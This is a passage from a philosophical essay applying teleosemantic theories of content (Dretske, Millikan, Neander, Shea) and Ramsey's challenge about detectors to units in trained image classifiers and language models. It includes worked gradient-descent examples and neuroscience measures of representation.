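Wentworth suggested asking what training optimised a horse direction to do, which is a question about its function. Teleosemantic theories make content depend on functions. In the version closest to indicator theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. This allows for error because a part can fail to perform its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland that has the function of secreting melatonin but can't secrete any. Likewise, a unit with the function of indicating dogs could become active for a fox, and this would be an error rather than evidence that the unit represents something broader than dogs.

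An instrument gets its function from the people who use it. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people could use the same tube as a pressure gauge. If a unit in a neural network got its function in this way, its content would be derived. Most teleosemantic theorists therefore define a part's function by its history, as whatever earlier parts of the same kind did that explains why the part exists today. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is a function of hearts.

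### Dretske on recruitment

Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* describes how learning could give a state a function:

1. An internal state C indicates a condition F.
2. Because C indicates F, learning turns C into a cause of some movement M.
3. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F.

Suppose a young bird has a state C that occurs when a certain red berry is in view. Berries taste good, so the bird learns to peck when C occurs. If C had accompanied red pebbles instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the bird would not have formed the habit. So C now causes pecking partly because it indicates berries. If a red bead later sets off C, the bird pecks at the bead, and C misrepresents it as a berry.

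On Dretske's 1981 theory, C's content depended on what C indicated during the learning period. The later theory adds that C's indicating it must also have been the reason for the learning. If the berries always grow beside a particular moss, C indicates the moss too. But the moss didn't help make pecking rewarding, so C doesn't have the function of indicating it.

Dretske kept his strict definition of indication, so C must still never occur without a berry while the bird is learning. But he allowed the connection to be local. If only visitors ring the doorbells in his neighbourhood, a ring there indicates a visitor. It would no longer indicate one if people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them. Similarly, C could indicate berries in a valley without red beads.

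The magnetic bacteria from section 4, which Dretske discussed in a 1986 paper, show the main difficulty for this approach. Their magnets could point towards water with little oxygen only by pointing along the magnetic field. Natural selection favoured both at once, so it doesn't determine whether the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the water or of the field. Dretske answered that an organism that keeps learning has no complete list of cues, but Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the organism dies.

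### What the frog's state represents

A frog will flick its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. In a pond, most such things are flies, which the frog eats. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the brain state that triggers this response represents.

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau illustrates the idea with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkey that calls is the producer and the monkeys that respond are the consumers, and the call's content depends on when their response would help them survive. Inside the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. It helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so on Millikan's theory the state represents frog food. The state didn't have to be reliable, and it would still represent food if only three snaps in ten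 caught any, as long as those meals kept the ancestors alive.

The philosopher Karen Neander instead based content on what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to. As Collier puts it in *Seeing Past Causes*, her rule is that a nonconceptual state represents F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. Nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eyes, and evolution can't have selected the visual system for a sensitivity it never had. So on Neander's theory, the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving.

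Neander's theory also includes a rule for the distality problem. The visual system responds to the fly by responding to light on the retina, but not the reverse. If evolution selected the response to light as a means of responding to the fly, the content is the fly-like thing, not the light.

The same reasoning applies to the bacteria. Oxygen doesn't move their magnets, so under Neander's rule the magnets represent the direction of the magnetic field. Millikan holds that the bacteria need only the direction of less oxygen from the magnets. Dretske's doubts about the bacteria apply equally to a frog that never learns new cues.

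| Theory | Frog's state | Position of the bacterium's magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | undetermined | undetermined |
| Millikan | frog food | direction of less oxygen |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | direction of the magnetic field |

If someone drags a scrap of black paper past the frog, the frog's response is an error on Millikan's theory but correct on Neander's. Neander's theory still allows for some errors. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor food.

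Both theories have awkward consequences. A fly that carried a fatal infection would not have helped the frog's ancestors, so Millikan's content may have to be "uninfected food", and critics have added further conditions, such as the absence of a nearby crow. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to see it. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the taste for red spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in a kimu represents the absence of snorf, even if the kimu has never seen one and would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf. Millikan accepts this result. She asks how a tortoise could otherwise represent anything as food, since being nutritious isn't a visible property. Neander's theory avoids the problem with the kimu, but it needs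 a further account of how anything represents properties that can't be perceived directly.

The dog unit's consumers are the later layers. If they produce the right category only when the picture shows a dog, then "dog" is the right label on Millikan's theory. On Neander's theory, the content is more like "thing that looks like a dog", because the unit can respond only to properties of dogs that affect how they look.

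### One step of training

Fodor doubted that natural selection could give individual neurons functions like these. It might enlarge the brain or set aside a region for vision, but it is hard to believe it selected particular cells to respond to dogs. Training a network, by contrast, can change every weight. The usual method, gradient descent, uses the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

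Take a unit with two inputs, "snout" and "wheel", with weights of 0.6 and −0.2. The unit's activation a feeds an output for "dog" through a weight v of 0.5. A training picture has a snout input of 1 and a wheel input of 0, so a = 0.6 and the output is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The picture's label says "dog", so the output should have been 1, and the error e is 0.7. If the loss is half the square of the error and the step size is 0.1, the changes are:

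- change in v = 0.1 × e × a = 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042
- change in the snout weight = 0.1 × e × v × (snout input) = 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.035
- change in the wheel weight = 0, because the wheel input is 0

With the new weights, the same picture produces an output of about 0.34.

The weight changes in training depend on the input numbers, the current weights and the target, not on what was in front of the camera, what the word "dog" means or whether the label is true. If a photograph of a fox had produced the same inputs as a photograph of a dog, and someone had labelled it "dog" by mistake, every weight would have changed by the same amount.

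A single step therefore tells us little about functions, but many steps together look a lot like recruitment. In the example from section 2, a unit fires on 450 dogs, 60 foxes and 94 other images. Suppose that its activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and that training changes only v. Each dog that sets off the unit raises v in proportion to 1 − v, and each of the 154 false alarms lowers it in proportion to v. The changes balance when

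450(1 − v) = 154v, so v = 450/604 = 0.745

This is the probability that an image shows a dog when the unit fires. If the unit had fired at random, v would have ended up at about 0.05, the share of dogs in the collection. The unit drives the "dog" output strongly because it indicates dogs fairly well. Dretske's second step requires this kind of explanation, though he also insists on a perfect correlation.

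This also seems to help with the disjunction problem. If the unit had not fired on the 60 foxes, v would have reached 450/544, or 0.827, so its responses to foxes weakened the connection that training was building. But if the network also has an output for "fox", as InceptionV1 does for several species, the same calculation puts the unit's weight to that output at 60/604, or about 0.10, ten times what it would be for a unit that fired at random. Training would then have recruited the unit mostly as a sign of dogs, but also a little as a sign of foxes. Anyone who holds that content depends on recruitment has to decide whether the smaller contribution counts toward the unit's content.

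### Whether this is selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training gives a network's weights functions much as evolution gives organs functions. Weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, as do traits that increase fitness. They acknowledge that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss, but they don't think this difference matters, because evolution and training both distinguish success from failure.

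Training also differs from natural selection because nothing reproduces. It modifies one network instead of choosing among many. Justin Garson has argued that selection can consist in keeping some things and losing others, even if none of them reproduce. His argument was about neurons, but it applies equally well to weights.

The order of events is a greater difficulty for Dretske. In his account, C already indicates F, and learning then gives C a function. But training usually starts from random weights, when a unit indicates nothing in particular. Training then changes what the unit responds to and what it causes at the same time. In the example above, the change in the snout weight depends on v. If v had started at −0.5, the same picture would have made the unit respond less to snouts. To some extent, then, the unit comes to indicate dogs because it already affects the "dog" output, rather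 than the other way round.

Dretske's account fits better when a useful feature already exists and further training only connects it to a new output. Millikan's theory can handle both cases, because it holds that the producer and the consumer of a state adapt to each other, and requires only that the match between the state and the world explain the consumer's success.

### When two conditions always coincide

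Suppose every dog in the training set wears a collar and nothing else does. The loss is then the same whether we describe the target as "dog" or "collar", so it gives us no reason to assign one content rather than the other. The same problem arose with dogs and dog-shaped images in section 4.

The trained unit may still respond more to one than to the other. Suppose each dog picture produces a snout input of 1 and a collar input of 2, perhaps because collars are brightly coloured, and both inputs are 0 in all other pictures. If v stays at 1, the loss is zero whenever

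(snout weight) + 2 × (collar weight) = 1

A snout weight of 1 and a collar weight of 0 would make a pure snout detector, and weights of 0 and 0.5 would make a pure collar detector. Both would be perfect on this training set. If both weights start at zero, each step raises the collar weight by twice as much as the snout weight, and training stops when the snout weight is 0.2 and the collar weight is 0.4. The trained unit's activation is 0.2 for a dog without a collar and 0.8 for a cat with one.

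On Neander's theory, this unit's content is closer to "collar" than to "dog". On Millikan's, the content depends on what explained the later layers' success in matching the label. Somebody applied the label "dog" because they saw a dog, and they would have applied it to a photograph of the dog without its collar but not to one of the collar alone. So the content is "dog", and the cat in a collar causes an error, much as the red flag does for the kimu.

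Dogs caused the labels, and we can state this causal fact without mentioning what the labels mean. So Fodor's complaint about teachers, that the content depends on their intentions, doesn't carry over to labellers. But the content is still no more precise than the labellers were. They would also have written "dog" for a photograph of a convincing model dog, so if the training set contains no such photographs, the labels give us no reason to choose "dog" over "dog or perfect model of a dog" as the content.

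Fodor thought that conditions that always occur together were a fatal problem for all theories of this kind. If every small, dark, moving thing in the pond is a fly, snapping at small, dark, moving things is exactly as useful to a frog as snapping at flies, and we can describe the frog's detector as selected for detecting either. The standard reply is that selection for a property requires the property to have been a cause. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but they were selected for pumping and not for thumping, because the thumping didn't help animals survive.

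This reply works for hearts but not for frogs. The frog's tongue flicked because the prey was small, dark and moving, and the frog survived because the prey was nutritious, so both properties contributed to the selection of the detector. Evolution typically works through such causal chains. An altered gene might change an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen, which lets it graze on higher and richer pasture, and each link helps to explain why the gene spread. To get a single content, a theory has to specify which link counts. Millikan and Neander choose different links, and Nicholas Agar combines them, so that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing. David Papineau doubts that creatures as simple as frogs need a definite content.

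In a later version of the objection, Fodor used properties that necessarily occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles. A defender can reply that if two properties have all the same effects, they are arguably one property under two descriptions. If their effects differ, as the effects of having a heart and having kidneys do, the properties can affect selection differently.

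### Language models

An image classifier receives pictures of dogs, but a language model may receive only text, and it is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the internal states of such a model can be about anything other than text. In the final version (2026), they say that to do so, the states must have the right causal and informational relations to the world and a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying this information.

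They think language models easily meet the information requirement. People wrote the text the models are trained on, and what people wrote depends on how the world is. This connection to the world is indirect, but so are many of the connections people rely on. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, yet people can think about it because they have heard or read about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument about selection concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. In one common method, people rank the model's answers by standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Internal states that help produce true answers tend to survive this process because they carry information about the facts.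 They conclude that these states have the function of carrying that information. The model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to hold, since a state can have a function that it often fails to perform.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* presents the objection that fine-tuning directs representation towards what people believe rather than towards the world. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. They prefer the true answer in 950 cases and the false one in the other 50, where they share a popular misconception. A state that tracked the truth would predict 950 of their choices, while a state that tracked their beliefs would predict all 1,000. Tracking the raters' beliefs would therefore give a lower loss.

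The objection is about which function a state has, so pointing out that a state can perform its function badly doesn't answer it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters' beliefs are only a means of reaching the facts, just as light on the retina is a means of reaching the fly. But a frog that swallows a scrap of paper gets no food, whereas a model that repeats the raters' misconception gets its full reward. The objection is weaker when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, as when developers reward a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. Even then, "passes these tests" describes what is rewarded better than "works correctly" does.

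Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough to give a model the function of tracking facts. Suppose there are 100 facts and 1,000 ways of phrasing each. A model could memorise all 100,000 sentences, or it could keep track of just 1,100 items, the 100 facts and the 1,000 phrasings. Training therefore pushes the model to develop states that track the facts behind the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and tracking the facts can become a further function because it serves the first.

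According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, features at this stage represent only statistics about which words occur together. Widespread mistakes are again the best test. If most texts repeat the myth that goldfish have very short memories, a model that predicts text well must repeat it too, and a state that tracked goldfish's real memory would increase the loss. Text is least likely to differ from the facts in formal domains such as board games, where the list of moves determines the position of every piece. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say their tentative argument is most plausible in such domains.

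In 2023 they concluded that CLIP probably fails their second condition, although it learned from pictures as well as text. They saw no obvious way for matching images with captions to give its states a function that involves the world. But people write captions based on what is in the picture, so an image feature that indicates dogs helps CLIP find the right caption because it indicates dogs. If ratings of a chatbot's answers can give its states the function of tracking facts, captions should be able to do the same for CLIP, and category labels for InceptionV1.

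### Swampman and copied weights

If functions depend on history, two systems that are exactly alike can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" would talk as Davidson did and fool Davidson's friends, but none of its parts would have a history of selection or learning. Teleosemantic theories therefore imply that its thoughts have no content, which many philosophers find absurd.

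Dretske compared Swampman with a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel that a junkyard storm assembled by chance. In the duplicate, the needle that looks like a fuel gauge doesn't move with the level in the tank. The gauge isn't broken, even if we want to call it that, because nobody designed it to do anything. Millikan and Neander add that intuitions about imaginary cases can't settle what content is, just as intuitions couldn't have settled what water is made of.

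Developers train a network once and then copy its weights to thousands of computers. Each copied weight has its value because the original weight helped to reduce the loss, just as a newborn's heart has a function before its first beat because of what earlier hearts did. The copies are therefore not Swampmen, since Davidson's Swampman resembles him by pure coincidence. A network would be a Swampman if its random starting weights happened to match those of a trained network, but this will never happen with millions of weights.

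A more realistic problem arises when a researcher calculates which weights would make a unit respond to vertical edges and enters them by hand. The unit behaves just like a trained one, but it did not acquire a function through learning or selection.

Nicholas Shea's theory is more flexible about such cases. It relies on task functions, his term for outcomes that a system produces robustly in a range of circumstances and that some process has stabilised. The process can be evolution, learning or design, as Landau and Keren explain. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they would acquire it once he began to interact with his surroundings and learn from feedback. A network with fixed weights can't learn this way. But if a company made thousands of random networks and kept the one that was best at recognising dogs, that network's success would explain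 why it was still in use.

On Shea's view, the hand-made edge detector could have a function by design. This is sensible for artefacts, but it makes the function depend on the designer's purposes, so it doesn't obviously give the unit underived content. One could instead ignore history and define a part's function as what it currently contributes to the system, as Robert Cummins does. Swampman's heart would then have a function. But a part that can't currently do something wouldn't have the function of doing it, so it couldn't malfunction, and functions were introduced to account for malfunction.

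### Features that arise as by-products

Not everything in a trained network is there because it was useful. A feature could be left over from the random starting weights, or it could accompany a useful feature, as the heart's thumping accompanies its pumping. Such a feature might indicate a condition very well without having the function of indicating it.

Mere persistence isn't enough for a function either. Larry Wright, who gave the first detailed philosophical account of functions based on history, originally proposed that something has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z. He later admitted a counterexample in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, but that isn't its function. Similarly, if a unit of the kind in InceptionV1 stays at zero for every training picture, the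 loss has no effect on its incoming weights, so the unit may stay silent for the rest of training. Its silence then helps to preserve itself but has no benefit. Wright amended his proposal to require that the effect be beneficial. For a network, the natural equivalent is that the feature helped to reduce the loss.

Some training methods make useless features less likely to survive by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. If a weight shrinks by 0.1% per step and no other update restores it, it falls to 37% of its original value after 1,000 steps and to less than 1% after 5,000. A weight that stays large has probably been contributing something, though perhaps not what the feature's label suggests.

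The distinction between functions and by-products also helps to explain why some responses count as errors. The false reading of 0.62 in the pentagon example did not lower the loss, and it remained after training only because five directions had to fit into two numbers. On a functional theory, the combination that produces this reading is therefore not part of what the direction represents.

Millikan objects more generally to making indication itself a function. Her visual system can't have the function of ensuring that human visual states in general correlate with red things, because it has no influence on anyone else's. She thinks such correlations are a side effect of each system's working properly, like the sound of the heart. Neander's theory avoids this objection, since a single visual system can have the function of responding to red. A theory can also avoid it by saying that the dog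 unit's function is to respond to dogs, rather than to maintain a correlation across a collection of pictures.

Functions can also lapse. An emu's wings descend from wings selected for flight, but flying is no longer their function, so some philosophers count only recent selection. Similarly, a feature might help a network early in training and become redundant once a better one develops. Researchers can look for such cases by setting the feature to zero in copies of the network saved at different stages of training. If this raises the loss in the early copies but not in the later ones, the feature may have lost its function, unless a backup in the later copies compensates for its removal.

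## Whether a detector is a representation at all

Even if training gave the dog unit the function of becoming active for dogs, the unit might react to dogs without representing them. A kidney also has a function that it can fail to perform, and nobody thinks that it represents the blood it filters. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that most detectors react to things without representing them. As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, he asked people who worked on early neural networks how the units served as representations, and they often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

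### The job description challenge

*Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of Ramsey's book, presents what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who calls an internal state a representation should be able to explain how it functions as one. In particular, the fact that the state stands for something must be relevant to what it does in the system. Ramsey gives the example of a biologist who claims that an organ contains a pump but, when asked how it pumps, explains only that it absorbs a chemical, which describes a sponge rather than a pump.

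A theory of content doesn't automatically explain what makes something serve as a representation. A compass needle indicates north because its position depends on the earth's magnetic field. It serves as a representation because people use it to find out which way they are facing. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing what people do with compasses. Ramsey thinks philosophers have often explained something like the needle's dependence on the magnetic field and assumed that they had explained representation.

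If we imagine an inner reader who understands the states of a brain or a network, we have to explain that reader's understanding. But if reacting to a state is enough to count as reading it, almost everything is a representation. Ramsey thinks Millikan leaves too much unexplained, because it is unclear what it means for one part of a brain to "consume" a representation. Millikan also seems to allow that the flow of adrenaline in a threatening situation is something like a representation. Dretske explains representation in purely mechanical terms, but Ramsey thinks those terms fit many things that represent nothing.

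Showing that we can describe a system as if it had representations is not enough. We can describe a rock as believing that it ought to keep still, but this doesn't help us understand rocks.

### Detectors as relays

Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, uses the word "receptor" for what neuroscientists often call a detector. A receptor responds reliably to some condition and then affects other parts of the system. Ramsey thinks this makes it a causal relay, like the firing pin of a gun. Pulling the trigger reliably moves the pin, which sets off the cartridge, but we can explain how the gun works without supposing that the pin represents the trigger. Similarly, certain pixels activate the dog unit, which raises the output for "dog", and this explanation would lose nothing if we stopped saying that the unit represents dogs.

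Relays are also very common. Thermostats and immune cells, for example, respond to particular conditions and cause particular effects. Ramsey asks us to imagine a theory of the mind that is supposed to do without representations. Even this theory would presumably include internal states that respond to certain inputs. If responding to an input is enough to represent it, the theory would be representational after all, and the claim that minds work by using representations would be trivial.

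Dretske's recruitment account seems to avoid this problem, because it says that a detector comes to have its effects as a result of what it indicates. Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, quotes Ramsey's 2003 reply. Ramsey grants that the magnets in Dretske's bacteria came to control swimming because they respond reliably to where the oxygen-free water is. But the bacterium's flagella, which propel it, don't use the magnets to discover anything about the water. For Ramsey, one thing carries information about another only in the sense that someone could learn about the second from the first. Salay illustrates this with a drop of water on some salt. An observer could infer from the dissolving salt that a liquid is present, but the salt dissolves whether or not anyone does.

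Ramsey also imagines planting a tree to shade his yard. He plants it because of a reliable connection between the tree and the shade, but he doesn't learn anything from it. Likewise, a component can be part of a system because it covaries with some condition, even if nothing uses it as a sign of that condition. Ramsey could accept that training gave the dog unit a strong connection to the "dog" output because the unit indicates dogs fairly well, and still deny that the network uses the unit as a sign of dogs.

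The tree is useful because it blocks the sun, and the firing pin because it strikes hard. The unit's activation of 1.5 has no such use of its own. Any other number would work as well if later weights changed to match, so the activation helps the network only because of what it correlates with. This difference supports Dretske, but not decisively. A doorbell switch is also useful only because it closes when someone presses the button, yet most people would be content to call it a relay rather than a representation.

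Salay draws a stronger conclusion than Ramsey, that nothing could justify calling a neuron a detector. Salay argues that being a detector is a role in a larger system, much as an ant is a worker only as part of a colony, whereas we describe neurons by their own properties. But an individual ant is a worker while it lives in a colony, so it seems that a neuron could be a detector while it belongs to a brain that uses it as one. Salay is right, though, that we can't tell whether a neuron is a detector by looking at the neuron alone.

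### Rupert's three conditions

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, uses the surrounding system to answer Ramsey. He builds on Dretske's ideas and proposes that a detector is a mental representation if:

1. it belongs to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour, such as holding a conversation or planning a building;
2. it contributes to this behaviour partly by tracking something and helping to direct behaviour towards that same thing;
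3. it has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as backpropagation, the method that calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error.

Suppose a state in someone's brain is active when an acquaintance, John, is present. It helps the person say "Hi, John" and give John something he had asked to borrow. One day the person says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. We could say that the state represents "John or Tom", which would fit everything that has happened so far. Rupert compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches existing data so closely that it predicts new data badly. The content "John" explains why the greeting to Tom resembled the earlier greetings, and it will probably predict the person's later behaviour better.

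Rupert replies to the argument that relays are everywhere by saying that the same is true of the materials of every science except fundamental physics. Electrostatic forces act throughout nature, but they also help cells read DNA, and nobody concludes that DNA has no special role in biology. Ramsey told Rupert that this misses the point. Ramsey's worry is that detectors pass on a cause inside a cognitive system, just as they do outside it.

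Rupert's best answer to that worry is the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. Seeing edges helps people see a table, which they can then put a cup on or push against a door to keep intruders out. The cells contribute to both actions, but no single action always follows when they fire.

The argument depends mostly on the second condition and this example. A firing pin would still be a relay if someone built it into a robot that could hold a conversation. Training by backpropagation doesn't turn a relay into a representation either, since it also adjusts the weights of units that only pass a signal to one output. It is also unclear how far InceptionV1 satisfies the second condition, because its dog unit helps to choose the name of a breed, which is a rather limited kind of behaviour towards dogs.

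### Crickets, maps and plants

Ramsey accepts some internal representations. His main examples are models whose parts are related to each other in the same way as the parts of the thing they model, as the dots on a map are. Many philosophers now use this kind of structure to separate representations from mere detectors. A more liberal view counts detectors as representations too, even cells in the retina. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, doubts that requiring this structure can exclude detectors.

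His example is a cell that helps a cricket escape from bats. Suppose the cell is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't, and fires 50 times faster when it is on. The frequency of the ultrasound is 20,000 times higher than that of ordinary background noise. A relation between the cell's two states therefore corresponds to a relation between two kinds of sound, and the cricket escapes because each state occurs with the corresponding sound. On a loose definition, the cell is as much a structural representation as a map is.

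A stricter definition requires the system to use the relations themselves, as a traveller uses the distance between two dots on a map to judge the distance between two cities. Nothing in the cricket uses the ratio between the firing rates, so its cell does not meet this definition. But Artiga suspects that such additional requirements, rather than structure as such, may then provide the explanation. Artiga has also defended the liberal view, whose supporters can argue that if our best theories of content and error apply to simple detectors, surprise is not a reason to reject the theories.

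Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that Ramsey's two kinds of state are not really distinct, because anything that meets the conditions for a structural representation also meets those for a receptor, and vice versa. He also argues that structural representations exist in plants. Many plants have an internal clock, a chemical cycle about a day long whose stages correspond to times of day. The clock lets a plant prepare for dawn while it is still dark, but few people would say that the plant has a mind.

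Ramsey could answer that he was asking what makes something a representation, and that plants may have representations. But then he can't object to detectors merely because they also occur in thermostats and immune systems. Morgan thinks maps seem better than detectors because we confuse maps with the mental models people use to remember or imagine absent things. He doesn't conclude that detectors are good enough, because he thinks explaining those abilities will take a richer notion than either structure or detection.

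### Evidence from neuroscience

Neuroscientists often describe neurons as representing things, and they have their own standards of evidence for this. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence into four kinds. Let s be the condition that a neural response r may represent, and let n be anything else that might affect r. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and I is mutual information.

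- Sensitivity, I(s; r)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the condition that the response removes.
- Specificity, I(s; r)/H(r), is the share of the variation in the response that the condition accounts for.
- Invariance, 1 − I(n; r | s)/H(r | s), is high if other things make little difference to the response once the condition is fixed.
- Functionality means that later processes use the information that the response carries about the condition.

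We can apply the first three measures to the dog unit in the earlier example with 10,000 images, where the mutual information between firing and "dog" was 0.192 bits. The uncertainty about whether an image shows a dog is 0.286 bits, and about whether the unit fires, 0.329 bits. Dividing the mutual information by each of these gives a sensitivity to dogs of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.58. The unit's invariance to whether the image shows a fox is 0.80. For "dog or fox", sensitivity and specificity are both 0.66. Sensitivity is therefore slightly higher for the content "dog", while specificity is higher for "dog or fox".

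These three numbers would be the same if nothing in the network used the unit, so only functionality bears on Ramsey's challenge. Pohl and colleagues give the example of Salzman and others (1990), who stimulated monkey neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction. The monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. This is much better evidence of functionality than a correlation, because a correlation can also arise when activity spills over into a brain area that has no part in producing the report.

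A 2026 special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* took up the dispute. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, John Krakauer and Ramsey argue in the issue that Pohl and colleagues overstate what representations add, because treating the neurons as causal mediators would explain and predict just as much. The experiment on monkeys is open to this objection, since stimulating the neurons would change the report even if they were only relays between motion and report, just as a gun will fire if someone strikes the pin by hand. Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard for representation, which might depend on how higher-level computations use the state.

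*Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint that also criticises Pohl and colleagues, accepts that there are representations at higher levels of analysis but finds no compelling evidence that neurons serve as representations. Krakauer associates representation with deliberate thought, such as contemplating black holes or imagining Narnia, and thinks that most intelligent behaviour doesn't need it. An arctic fox, for example, can live on ice without wondering what ice is. If Krakauer is right, we shouldn't expect to find representations in an image classifier.

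Pohl and colleagues require a functional response to be more than a trigger, since it must make its information available for combination with other processes. But changing a neuron and observing one report doesn't show that the brain combines information.

Evidence can also come from behaviour. Aizawa, in *Evidence for Representation*, points out that scientists often infer something unobserved because it would explain what they have observed. In 1948, Edward Tolman inferred from how rats found their way through mazes that they had cognitive maps. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded cells in the hippocampus that seemed to represent a rat's position, which made them a candidate for the maps Tolman had already inferred.

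B. F. Skinner complained that it is suspiciously easy to invent inner ideas with exactly the properties needed to explain some behaviour. Aizawa replies that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley relied on the same kind of inference in their Nobel Prize-winning work, though he admits the limits of such inference are still unclear. Finding cells that fit the hypothesis makes Skinner's complaint less worrying.

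Researchers who label units usually start with a unit and look for what activates it. To follow Tolman, they could start instead with an ability, such as answering questions about a dog after it has walked out of frame in a video. If the network can do this for many dogs and many questions, it probably keeps some record of the dog, and a feature that stays active after the dog has gone would be a good candidate for that record.

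### Whether deep networks meet the challenge

In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) argues that deep networks contain states that satisfy Ramsey's job description. His example is a greyscale photograph with about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible levels of grey. The number of possible pictures of this size has more than 3.7 million digits, so no network could learn the right answer for each one separately. Networks succeed because their design suits regularities in the physical world. Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves adaptively must have internal states with systematic causal, informational and structural relations to the world.

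Poldrack's argument is a good one for thinking that networks need states that preserve what matters in a picture and discard the rest. But a machine that sorts coins by diameter also discards everything else about them, and Ramsey could still call its parts relays. He could also object that if every adaptive system must contain representations, the word has become as trivial as he feared. The argument helps more if we ask how networks avoid learning every picture separately. One way is to reuse features, so that an edge detector helps to recognise cats, chairs and cars.

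The dispute may be partly verbal. In machine learning, as Poldrack explains, learning a representation means changing the format of the input to make some task easier, for example by turning levels of grey into edges. Every layer of InceptionV1 contains a representation of the picture in this sense, whether or not any of its activity could be false. Sprevak and Fallon report an argument by Nina Poth and Annika Schuster that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science over what content representations have, whether they can misrepresent and how systems use them. If Poth and Schuster are right, an engineer who calls the dog unit a representation and a philosopher who denies this could both be correct.

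### Two dog units

Suppose two networks contain dog units that respond to exactly the same pictures. In the first network, the unit has one connection, to an output that reads "dog" whenever the unit is active. Ramsey's description fits this unit well. The picture activates the unit, the unit activates the output, and calling the unit a representation explains nothing further about how the network works.

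The second network describes scenes. It has other units for a lead (l), water (w) and sheep (s), each also 0 or 1, and it computes:

- "someone is walking a dog" = max(0, d + l − 1)
- "a dog is swimming" = max(0, d + w − 1)
- "the sheep have no dog with them" = max(0, s − d)

When this dog unit becomes active, its effect depends on what else is in the picture. It can produce either of the first two descriptions, prevent the third or do nothing. Zina Ward, whose paper Sprevak and Fallon also summarise, uses a similar idea to separate commands from mere triggers. She argues that a state such as a motor command represents its outcome if the way it brings about that outcome doesn't tie it to one specific behaviour.

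Suppose that a fox swimming near some sheep activates the dog unit. The network then reports that a dog is swimming and fails to report that the sheep are without a dog. If the unit represents dogs, both errors have one explanation, which is that it misrepresented the fox as a dog. We can also predict that if an engineer adds a computation that depends on whether there is a dog, connecting it to this unit should work. A list of the unit's existing effects gives no reason to expect this.

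Ramsey could say that three relays are still relays, and the formulas indeed don't mention dogs. But we could also describe each step in a machine's use of an internal map without mentioning the terrain. Ramsey accepts the map as a representation because the machine succeeds by using something that corresponds to the terrain. The second network likewise succeeds at three different tasks because d corresponds to the presence of a dog. Its unit also comes closer to the standard that Ramsey and Krakauer propose, since further computations use its activity.

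Having many effects isn't enough to make something a representation. Adrenaline speeds up the heart, widens the airways and releases sugar into the blood, all of which help in an emergency. These effects tend to occur together, whereas the effects of the dog unit vary with other information about the scene. The difference is one of degree, because adrenaline's effects also depend somewhat on the state of the body. There is no particular number of computations at which a relay becomes a representation.

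InceptionV1's dog head unit falls between the two examples. Later layers combine its activity with other evidence, but the final output is always a category label. A direction in a large language model can be a stronger candidate for a representation, because many later layers can read it and it may affect a translation, a story or the answer to a question. Those layers may not use the direction, however, so researchers have to intervene on it to find out what depends on it.

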